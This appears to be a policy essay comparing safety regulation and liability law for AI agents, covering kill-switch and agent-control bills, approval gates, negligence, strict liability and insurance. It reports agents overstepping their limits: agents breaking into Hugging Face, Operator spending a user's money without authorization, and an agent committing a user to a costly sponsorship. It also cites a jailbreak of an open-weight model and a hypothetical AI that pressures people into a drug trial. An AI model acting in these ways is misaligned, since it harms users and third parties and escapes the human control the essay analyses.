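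Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argues that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being turned off, and that policymakers should require monitoring instead of interlocks, according to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. He disagrees about which precaution to require, but does not propose leaving the choice to developers.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when any bill that has not become law lapses. House Democrats have elected Lieu to chair their caucus from January, which should help a new version if this one fails. In September the Senate blocked a similar proposal, Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act.

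### Standards for controlling agents

The Stop Rogue AI Act is closer to a rule on interlocks for everyday agents. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House in September 2026. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, to write standards for finding, identifying and controlling agents. The standards would show organisations how to keep an inventory of the agents on their systems and detect attacks such as prompt injection. Organisations would also need to be able to "allow, deny, or revoke" an agent's access and actions at any time, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Denying an action before it happens is an interlock, whereas revoking access is a shutdown control.

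The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, as Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* explains, and NIST would have a year to write them. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. The duty would therefore fall on deployers, but it could also affect how developers design agents. A developer that wanted federal customers would need to sell a product with these safeguards, and might find it simpler to include them in every version. Developers with no federal customers could ignore the standards. Giella reported on 19 November that Congress had made little progress towards new federal standards of any kind.

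### OpenAI's proposals and the White House accord

OpenAI has also asked for binding rules, though mostly on testing and monitoring. In June 2026 it proposed that the federal government evaluate the most capable models before release, without giving regulators the power to decide whether companies may deploy them, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law that makes large AI companies publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. It had lobbied against the law a year earlier, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*.

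On 9 September OpenAI's head of global affairs went further, calling for mandatory national requirements that depend on what a model can do (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Developers would have to monitor for models that overstep their limits, show that effective safeguards are in place, and promptly notify any organisation whose systems their models break into. But monitoring is not an interlock, and a developer could comply with most of these proposals and still sell an invoice agent that pays $40,000 to a new account without human approval.

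Neither of the two documents that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 creates a binding technical duty. One is an executive order on terminology, which makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The other is a voluntary accord in which the heads of leading AI companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it leaves open turning these steps into law later.

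The pact's closest thing to a technical commitment, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), is a promise to work to ensure that AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This promise describes a result and leaves each company to choose the controls. Undercutting is a problem among auditors too. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues for rules that would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who do not. The author has a commercial interest in such rules, but a company that can pick its own auditor does have a reason to prefer an undemanding one.

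### Do rules lag behind the technology?

A common objection is that technology changes faster than governments can write rules. In its comments on OpenAI's June proposals, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, gives the example of a law on reporting cyberattacks that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. The institute adds that OpenAI's proposals rely on the term "severe risk" without defining it, and that there are no agreed methods for measuring several of the dangers they mention.

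Rules last longer when they specify a result and leave the choice of technology open. The oven standard limits how much radiation may escape and sets what an interlock must withstand, but it leaves most of the engineering to manufacturers. That is one reason it still works after more than fifty years. A similar rule might bar an agent from paying a newly added bank account until a person approves the payment. The rule would apply to today's language models and whatever replaces them, because it restricts payments regardless of what kind of model makes them.

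Rules based on a model's abilities or training costs will need revising more often. If training becomes cheaper, a model as capable as today's could fall below the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill allows for this by requiring the department to update its main definitions every year, but the experience with the 2022 law makes it doubtful that an agency could keep to that timetable. The objection is therefore strong against rules that try to define dangerous models, and weaker against rules on a few familiar actions such as moving money or deleting records. It is also strong for agents that work through a web browser, because the list of actions they could take has no clear end.

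### Do rules protect large companies?

The other objection is that large companies welcome rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. OpenAI's change of position on SB 53 raises this suspicion. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a technology executive, Darren Kimura, who warns that competitors may lack the resources to absorb the costs. OpenAI has said its own stronger safeguards took "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research.

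The concern is reasonable because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose that designing an approval gate and having it independently tested costs 2 million euros. That is 0.02 euros per payment for a developer whose agents make 100 million payments in the first year. For one whose agents make a million, it is 2 euros per payment, which is more than the gate could save in the earlier example. Secrecy can add to smaller developers' disadvantage. Fortune reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that in August 2026 smaller AI labs were unhappy about a federal framework that the government had not made public.

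The usual answer is to exempt small companies. Lehane wants frontier safety rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, and the AI Kill Switch Act has its $500 million revenue threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) likewise argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers and not to particular models or uses. An exemption makes sense for dangers that only the most advanced models pose, but it fits everyday agents badly, because a small developer's agent can send money to a thief just as easily as a large one's. Small developers are also the most likely to be judgment-proof, so an exemption would remove the rule where liability is weakest.

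The oven standard has no exemption for small manufacturers. Governments could keep rules for agents affordable without one, for example by publishing free tests or by requiring only interlocks that cost little to add. They could also place the duty on the operator of the system that receives the agent's request. If banks had to offer accounts with built-in spending caps and fixed lists of payees, each bank would build the controls once, and even the smallest agent developer could use them.

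## The case for making developers pay for harm

A safety rule can require only the precautions that its authors have thought of. The developer of an invoice agent has more information, including its own test results, customers' complaints and logs of what the agent did before each mistake. If the logs show that most stolen payments follow a change in a supplier's e-mail address, the developer can add a check on such changes within days, while a regulator might never learn of the pattern.

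Economists call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the "least cost avoider". *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that this is generally the developer, which chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread their cost across all its customers through the price. Other people have trouble detecting faults in such a complex system.

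Liability can also reward a developer for inventing something better than the standard precaution. In the earlier invoice example, the approval gate leaves an expected loss of 0.10 euros per payment. Suppose the developer finds a way to halve that loss, which costs 0.02 euros per payment. A rule that requires only the gate gives the developer no reason to add the new measure, and neither does negligence if courts regard the gate as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the measure saves the developer money if it has to pay for more than 40% of the losses. As Shavell's models show, strict liability also discourages uses of the agent that are not worth their risk.

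Liability also doesn't need a list of dangerous actions. This is useful for agents that work through a web browser, since few people drafting a rule would have thought to protect, for example, the waiting list for a gym class. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the common law can apply old liability principles to new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Victims can already sue under existing law, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes such lawsuits as one of the main ways to get compensation while federal AI legislation moves slowly.

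These advantages depend on developers expecting to lose in court if they leave out a sensible precaution.

### How a US court judges a missing interlock

Many US courts follow the test in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under this test, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. Lawyers call this the risk-utility test because the court weighs the danger the alternative would remove against its cost and any loss of usefulness. The test is close to the Hand formula, applied to a product's design.

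Product liability mostly excludes purely financial losses, so an agent that can injure someone is a better example than the invoice agent. Suppose a care home uses an agent to order medicines, and the developer sold the agent without an approval gate. The agent misreads a doctor's e-mail and orders ten times the right dose, and a resident who takes it is seriously injured.

The resident's lawyers would first describe the alternative, the same agent with a gate that holds any dose change until a nurse approves it. They would have to show that the developer could have built the gate at the time of sale, perhaps by pointing to a competitor that offers one. They would then argue that a nurse would probably have noticed a tenfold increase.

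The next step is to compare the gate's cost with the harm it would prevent. Suppose one dose change in 50,000 goes badly wrong and does $100,000 of harm, an expected loss of $2 per change. A gate that prevents nine in ten of these accidents avoids $1.80 of expected harm per change. If it takes up 50 cents of a nurse's time per change, the resident should win. If it costs $3 per change, the developer should win, even though the gate would have prevented this injury.

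The court would also have to decide which company's product was defective. Under the *Restatement*, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and doing so made the product defective. A company that only supplied the language model could argue that the model was sound and that the missing gate was the agent developer's responsibility.

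Some states make the victim's task easier. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once a victim shows that a design caused an injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. That would help the resident considerably, because the developer has most of the data.

The developer might reply that its manual told staff to check every dose. Under the *Restatement*, a warning is no substitute for a reasonable design change that would remove the danger, and the EU's machinery rules similarly put design changes before warnings. A stronger reply would be that the care home had turned down an optional gate. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), New York's highest court ruled for the maker of a school bus whose buyer had declined a reversing alarm. It held that a manufacturer can escape liability if the buyer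 knows the product well, knows the safety feature is available and can weigh the risk, and if the product is reasonably safe without the feature in some normal uses. An agent developer could use this ruling to defend selling its gates as extras, at least to expert customers.

### When a whole industry leaves out a precaution

US courts could also reject a developer's argument that nobody else in the industry uses such gates, relying on *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had taken shelter after receiving radio forecasts of the storm, but these two had no working radio sets.

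Few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Learned Hand, who set out his formula fifteen years later, accepted that common practice is usually careful. But he wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". The court held that the tugs should have had a suitable radio because one cost little and was reasonably reliable.

The ruling prevents an industry from setting its own legal standard by neglecting a precaution. Someone harmed by an AI agent may not need the ruling, because competing developers already take different precautions. For example, ChatGPT Agent pauses for approval before a checkout, which is evidence that a similar browser agent could have done the same.

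If a model decides when to ask for approval, the approval step can fail just as a trained refusal can. OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without authorization, and the same failure might have allowed much larger losses, according to ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025). A victim's lawyers could propose, as the alternative design, a check in the program outside the model.

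### Proving what caused the harm

Victims must also show that the missing precaution caused their loss, which is difficult when nobody can fully explain why a model acted as it did. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can often avoid this problem. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the software. A court might similarly infer fault if an agent pays $40,000 to a new account without human approval.

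Liability is harder to apply to precautions that work only some of the time. Suppose a better model would have caught 30% of the forged bills that got through. US courts normally ask whether a precaution would more likely than not have prevented the loss, so every victim would lose and the developer would never pay for failing to use the better model. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice cases, under which damages equal the harm multiplied by the probability that the careless act caused it. A firm that lost $5,000 would then recover $1,500. Over many cases, the developer would pay for about as much harm as the better model would have prevented, which would give it the right incentive.

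### Does software count as a product?

A victim can sue for negligence whether an agent is a product or a service. But strict liability and the other special rules for defects generally apply only to products. The *Restatement* defines a product as tangible personal property, and includes other things, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them in a similar way. An agent that runs on its developer's computers for a monthly fee looks rather like a service.

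Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a program for estimating whether defendants would reoffend or miss court was not a product under New Jersey law. The court reasoned that the program was neither tangible nor close enough to something tangible, and that it provided information and guidance. In the 2023 litigation over social media addiction, a federal judge in California instead examined the apps feature by feature, comparing parental controls, for instance, with locks on physical products.

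In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had used the Character.AI chatbot app. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, rather than about the ideas and expressions in the chatbot's messages. The ruling came before any trial and does not bind other courts.

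The distinction between design and expression should favour people harmed by agents. A missing approval gate is a design feature, and a payment or a deleted file can do harm without anyone believing what the agent said. Even so, a developer in a state with no clear ruling can reasonably expect years of argument over whether product law applies, which weakens its incentive to add a gate today.

### Strict liability or negligence?

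Even if software is a product, a victim suing under strict product liability still has to prove a defect, and for a design defect that usually means the risk-utility test. Herbosch observes that courts usually treat harmful AI outputs as design defects, which brings the law close to negligence. Herbosch would treat poor training data like a manufacturing defect, so the maker would pay no matter how careful it was, and would keep negligence for users who knowingly take a risk.

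Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, wants to avoid the argument about defects. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) compares advanced models to blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste, which US law treats as ultrahazardous. Models are getting better at breaking into computer systems, and their safeguards are bound to be imperfect. If courts classed advanced AI as ultrahazardous too, strict liability would apply, and judges and juries would not need to interpret the latest research to decide what counts as reasonable care. Victims could recover the full loss from either the company hosting a model or its user.

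This argument faces several legal obstacles. As Porcaro acknowledges, courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to activities that risk physical harm, but much of the harm from agents is lost money or stolen data. The American Law Institute's summary also excludes activities in common use, and agents may soon be as common as e-mail. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold a shipper strictly liable for a toxic chemical that leaked from a tank car near Chicago, because ordinary care could have prevented such leaks. An invoice agent without a gate resembles the tank car, since an obvious precaution would have stopped most of the losses. Porcaro's argument fits a powerful model with hacking skills much better.

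The effect of liability also depends on which company pays. A cloud provider that hosts somebody else's model cannot retrain it or redesign the agent built on it, though it can refuse a dangerous customer or charge more. Holding the host liable therefore directly influences the design of the model or agent only when the host is also the developer, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face breach.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Victims would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the norms for these are still developing. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. His forecast seems the more likely of the two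 for ordinary agents, but Porcaro is arguing for what courts or state legislatures should do, not predicting what they will do.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is concerned with disasters so large that no company could pay for them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues for strict liability, and for punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) in cases that came close to something much worse. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and tricks or pressures people into taking part. They fall ill, and the developer can afford to compensate them, but the episode suggests that a similar system with more power could do far greater harm.

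Punitive damages in smaller cases would charge the developer in advance for the risk of a much larger harm. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, none of which its developer could pay for. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. If lesser failures of the same kind lead to five successful lawsuits a year, an extra $20,000 in damages in each would make the developer pay the full expected loss. This gets around the judgment-proof problem, because the developer pays while it still has money.

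The damages would be hard to calculate because a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand. Existing law also reserves punitive damages mostly for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition that Weil wants to relax. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If an agent's attack fails completely, usually nobody has suffered a loss to sue over.

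Ohm's proposal is narrower. He would make developers and deployers strictly liable for deaths and serious injuries tied to AI-related cyber incidents, and let consumers sue them for other losses from agents' cyberattacks, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

### Three bills in Congress

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September. It would settle whether AI software counts as a product by classifying every AI system as one under federal law. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office, compares AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can already sue the manufacturer.

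A victim could sue a developer for a careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or a dangerous defect. In a claim about careless design, the victim would have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not define that term. For a dangerous defect, the developer would be strictly liable even if it had taken "all possible care". The bill does not clearly state whether a victim relying on strict liability must also prove an alternative design. Strict liability would make a large difference if courts did not require that proof, but otherwise the two claims would often have the same result.

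Several other provisions would affect how developers design agents:

- Harm includes financial injury, so the bill covers money that an invoice agent sends to a thief.
- Developers could not use contracts to limit their liability unreasonably, or to make customers give up their rights.
- A developer would not be liable for harm caused solely by a customer's substantial modification. But this exception covers only changes that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated. If the developer supplied a setting that turns off the approval gate, it probably could not rely on the exception, so it would have a reason to make the gate hard to remove.
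- If the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the victim could recover from the deployer instead. Deployers would therefore have a reason to avoid developers that could not pay.

The bill's headings refer to harm to businesses, but its list of who may sue includes only attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals. A company that lost $40,000 through an invoice agent might therefore have no right to sue under the bill.

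The bill would also treat any product that breaks an applicable safety rule as defective, while compliance with the rule would count only as evidence in the developer's favour. Bexis (2025), on the Drug and Device Law blog, calls this provision biased and also criticises the bill's wide definition of harm. The imbalance would at least give developers a reason to do more than a rule requires. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists the bill as still with the Judiciary Committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), a similar proposal, dates from February.

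Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill covers only hacking and would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law under which prosecutors must generally prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that this requirement protects AI companies. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, so it is hard to show that any person intended a crime.

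*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) describes the bill's separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do. This second test is close to negligence, and the lack of an interlock such as network isolation would be obvious evidence against the developer. Roll Call had earlier described Hawley's plan as liability for "reckless design", which would be harder to prove, so developers' liability depends heavily on the bill's exact wording.

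According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), both tests would carry civil and criminal liability, and federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison. That threat would still deter managers whose company has too little money to pay damages. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators have introduced the bill, while LaCasse reports only that they plan to.

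The third proposal, the CLAIM Act, comes from Lori Trahan, a House Democrat. It was still a draft when Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on 7 October that it would make suing AI developers easier for third parties. Existing law does least for third parties, such as the gym customer, because they have no contract with the developer.

None of the three looks close to becoming law, and little of the congressional session remains. Roll Call reports that, at the September hearing, most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee stressed the need to compete with China.

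### Would companies keep fewer records?

One objection is that liability discourages developers from finding and recording faults. An engineer's note that an agent sometimes pays unverified accounts could become the main evidence against the developer. Companies might respond by testing less, deleting logs sooner and discussing problems only by phone. That would undermine the best argument for liability, which is that developers know their own systems.

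The law already discourages companies from destroying evidence. If a company deliberately destroys electronic records to keep them out of a lawsuit, a federal court can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach. Courts also generally do not let victims use a later repair as proof of an earlier fault, so a developer can usually add a gate after a theft without giving victims new proof that it was at fault. But these rules do not help if the company never made a record.

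The objection is stronger under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that knew of a danger and did nothing is in a worse position than one that didn't know, although courts also ask what a company should have known. Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it knew, so it loses less by investigating and can use what it learns to prevent the next claim. Its logs could still help a victim prove that the agent caused the harm. Weil's punitive damages would restore some of the incentive not to investigate if they depended on how much risk the developer knew about.

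Missing records could also weaken a developer's defense in court. The AI LEAD Act would let a court infer a defect when an accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and nothing else fully explains it. A developer with no logs would struggle to show that something else caused the accident. Requiring companies to keep logs would be more direct, but that takes a safety rule, which liability alone does not provide.

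### Would open-source developers withdraw?

The other objection is that strict liability could curtail open-source AI, as Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. Anyone can download, change and run an open-weight model. A company that gives one away earns nothing from each copy to cover future claims. It also cannot recall copies or stop users from removing the safeguards.

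Liability works fairly well for everyday agents. An approval gate sits outside the model, so liability for a missing one should fall mainly on the agent developer, whether the model is open or closed. The usual product liability rules also apply only to people in the business of supplying products, which protects hobbyists who publish code for free.

It is weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. Under the AI LEAD Act, the exception for modified products might not protect an open-weight developer, because users commonly strip out safeguards and the developer could reasonably have anticipated it. The bill has no exemption for free software either. Some developers would probably stop publishing their most capable models.

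If the expected harm from publishing a model is greater than its benefits, liability ought to lead the developer to withdraw it. But the developer of an open model would pay for the harm while most of the benefits went to other people, so it might also withdraw a model that was worth publishing. Herbosch makes a similar point about early AI products in general and suggests that society should sometimes bear part of the risk. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they regard as useful for defence.

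Foreign developers are even harder to reach. The same report describes how a British security company, Mindgard, got Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. A US court might never collect damages from a company in China. Under the AI LEAD Act, a US company that deployed such a model could have to pay in its place. That would give the US company a reason to add its own safeguards or choose another model, but it wouldn't give one to a criminal who downloaded the same model.

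## The case for combining the two

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell argues for using both safety rules and liability because they tend to fail in different circumstances. A single rule for all companies will be too strict for some and too lax for others, while liability is weaker when companies escape lawsuits or cannot pay. With both in place, the rule determines how much care low-risk companies take, and liability pushes high-risk companies to take more. For example, a rule could require an approval gate on every invoice agent. A developer whose customers make million-euro payments might then add a one-day delay because it fears a large claim.

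### Why a low minimum can lead to more care

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, show that a rule can help even if every victim sues and every company can pay, because a company has to choose its precautions before it knows what a court will regard as reasonable care. In a 1987 working paper version, they give genetic engineering as an example of a technology where that standard is very uncertain, and car accidents as a case where it is well known. The standard for AI agents is now about as uncertain as it was for genetic engineering then.

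In the model, x is the level of care, C(x) is its cost, A(x) is the expected harm, and R(x) is the probability that a court will demand more care than the company took. The best level of care minimises C(x) + A(x), but under negligence the company minimises C(x) + R(x)A(x). The company counts only part of the harm that more care would prevent, because it pays only if a court finds it negligent. However, more care also makes such a finding less likely, which gives the company a separate reason to be careful.

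Companies take too little care if the legal standard is very uncertain, if extra care is expensive, or if they expect courts to be lenient. When they know roughly what a court will demand, they may take too much care, because doing slightly more than the expected standard removes most of the risk of having to pay.

Kolstad and colleagues then add a rule that sets a minimum level of care, s. They assume that courts never demand less than the rule, so the probability that a court demands more than x rises from R(x) to R(x)/R(s).

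The invoice agent illustrates this, again with invented figures. Suppose the developer could replace the approval gate with a cheaper name check, which compares the name on a bank account with the supplier's name. The check costs 0.05 euros per payment and lowers the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.40. The developer thinks there is a 60% chance that a court would require no precaution, a 10% chance that it would require the name check, a 20% chance that it would require the gate, and a 10% chance that it would require the gate and a second control.

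| Developer's choice | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Developer's expected cost, negligence alone | Developer's expected cost, with a rule requiring the name check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Not allowed |
| Name check | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Approval gate | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.225 |
| Gate and second control | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Under negligence alone, the developer chooses the name check. If a rule makes the name check compulsory, a court can no longer require nothing, and the chances of the other three standards rise to 25%, 50% and 25%. A developer with only the name check now has a 75% chance of having to pay for its losses. The gate becomes the cheapest choice, although the rule does not require it.

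For this reason, Kolstad and colleagues conclude that the minimum should generally be below the best level of care. If the rule required the best level, companies would go beyond it in case a court demanded more.

The working paper acknowledges that the result depends on how the rule changes the developer's expectations. The developer might think that a court that would have required nothing will now require only the name check. The developer's chance of having to pay would then stay at 30%, and it would not add the gate unless the regulator required it. In a comment on the original article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) add that its argument needs another, fairly mild assumption.

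In other conditions, rules and liability are substitutes. If fear of lawsuits already makes companies too careful, adding a minimum standard increases the waste, so liability should be used alone. If victims have no realistic chance of winning, as could happen when many people each lose too little to notice, a rule should be used alone, and the regulator should set it at the best level of care. For agents, the uncertainty favours using both for now, but this argument will weaken as courts decide more cases.

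Another reason to use both is that damages may only partly compensate victims for deaths and serious injuries. D'Antoni and Tabbach find in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* that negligence liability alone can be inefficient in such cases, and that adding a rule may be best.

### When breaking a rule proves the fault

One way to combine the two is to let victims use a developer's violation of a safety rule as proof of negligence. Under the US doctrine of negligence per se, a company that breaks a safety law without a good excuse is automatically negligent, provided the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of victim. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court applied this doctrine to a man who had driven a buggy at night without the lights the law required. Some states treat a violation only as evidence of negligence.

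Suppose a state required an approval gate on changes to medicine doses, and a developer sold a care home an agent without one. A resident injured by a tenfold overdose would not have to show that the gate was worth its cost, because the legislature had already decided that. The resident would still have to prove that the gate would probably have prevented the injury. Similarly, under the *Restatement*'s product liability rules, a product that breaks a safety rule is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce.

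The purpose of the rule can therefore decide the case. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner failed to provide the pens that the law required for animals on deck, and a storm washed a customer's sheep overboard. The customer lost the lawsuit because the law was meant to prevent disease, not drowning. Similarly, a rule that required approval gates only to prevent payment fraud would not help the resident.

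In the EU, Article 10(2)(b) of the revised Product Liability Directive has much the same effect for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume a product is defective if the victim shows that it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the damage they suffered. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that another control made the agent just as safe.

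Making fault easier to prove increases the share of losses that the developer bears. In the earlier example, a developer under negligence fits the gate once that share exceeds 40%, so a presumption of fault that raised it from 30% to 45% would lead the developer to fit one. Victims would also help enforce the rule by suing where regulators had few inspectors. But this works well only if the rule is specific. If it required only "adequate human oversight", the resident would again have to argue that the agent needed a gate.

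### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects developers from liability if they meet certain conditions. A law could, for instance, protect developers that put an approval gate on every payment to a new account. Developers would then know what they had to do to avoid liability, and those that left out the gate could still be sued.

The *RISE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill that Republican Cynthia Lummis introduced that June, would create a safe harbour conditional on disclosure rather than technical controls. Before release, the developer would have to publish a model card describing how it trained and tested the product and what the risks are. It would also have to publish the product's main instructions, and explain known faults and suitable uses to professional users. It could withhold trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety.

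In return, the developer would be immune from civil liability for errors that occur when a licensed professional uses the product to serve a client. The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new type of failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose the immunity for later harm caused by the missing update.

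Suppose an accountant uses an invoice agent to pay a client's bills, and the developer has disclosed that the agent sometimes accepts forged bank details and pays without asking. If the agent then pays a thief, the safe harbour would probably protect the developer, even though the developer could have added a gate. The client might argue that selling an agent with such a serious known fault was reckless. The safe harbour would not apply if the client's own unlicensed clerk had been using the agent.

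In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis's office reasons that professionals keep their duty to check an AI system's output and are responsible for their advice. That makes sense for a program that drafts a letter for a lawyer to read, but much less for an agent that acts before the professional has seen anything. An approval gate would let the accountant check each payment, but the bill does not require one.

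On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as only introduced, and it will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress does not pass it. The White House has proposed wider protection in its March 2026 framework, which would shield developers from lawsuits and have Congress override state laws on their liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Unless developers had to adopt safeguards to qualify, such a shield would weaken their incentive to add a gate without requiring one.

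### The "reasonable agent"

Courts could also name the features they expect without granting immunity to developers that include them. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard of care with four parts:

- The agent must describe any high-risk action and get the user's approval first. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect other people, have legal consequences or involve significant sums of money.
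- When people may rely on its advice, the agent must show its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long tasks, the agent must check that it is still pursuing the user's goal, especially before it does something risky.
- The developer or deployer must keep tamper-evident logs of instructions, approvals and actions.

Yao applies the standard to an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid almost 4,000 euros to attend.

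Under Yao's standard, a court would first ask whether the agent had a spending cap or an approval gate for large commitments. If it had neither, the developer, the tool supplier or the deployer might be liable. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent general authority to spend his money, the court could reduce his damages. A setting that lets the agent act without approval would help the developer only if the user had made an informed and specific choice to turn it on.

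Judges could apply this standard without understanding how a language model works, because they would mainly check whether the agent had certain features. Yao points out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask for approval before some technical steps, like running commands. The standard would extend this practice to steps with financial or legal consequences. It would also give developers a reason to keep records, since a court could treat missing logs as evidence of a defective design.

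The weakness is that a feature may be present and still work badly. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to approval requests and that nobody has tested the standard against real court decisions. The standard is still an academic proposal, though some legislation takes a similar approach. California's AB 316, for example, stops companies from using an AI system's autonomy alone as a defence.

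### Insurers' conditions

An insurer can turn the threat of liability into something like a safety rule by refusing to cover agents that lack an approval gate, or by charging more to cover them. Suppose an insurer covers all losses from an invoice agent that makes a million payments a year. Ignoring the insurer's other costs, the premium would be 500,000 euros without a gate and 100,000 with one. The gate costs 200,000 euros, so adding it would save the developer 200,000 overall. If the insurer charged every developer the same premium, adding the gate would save the developer nothing.

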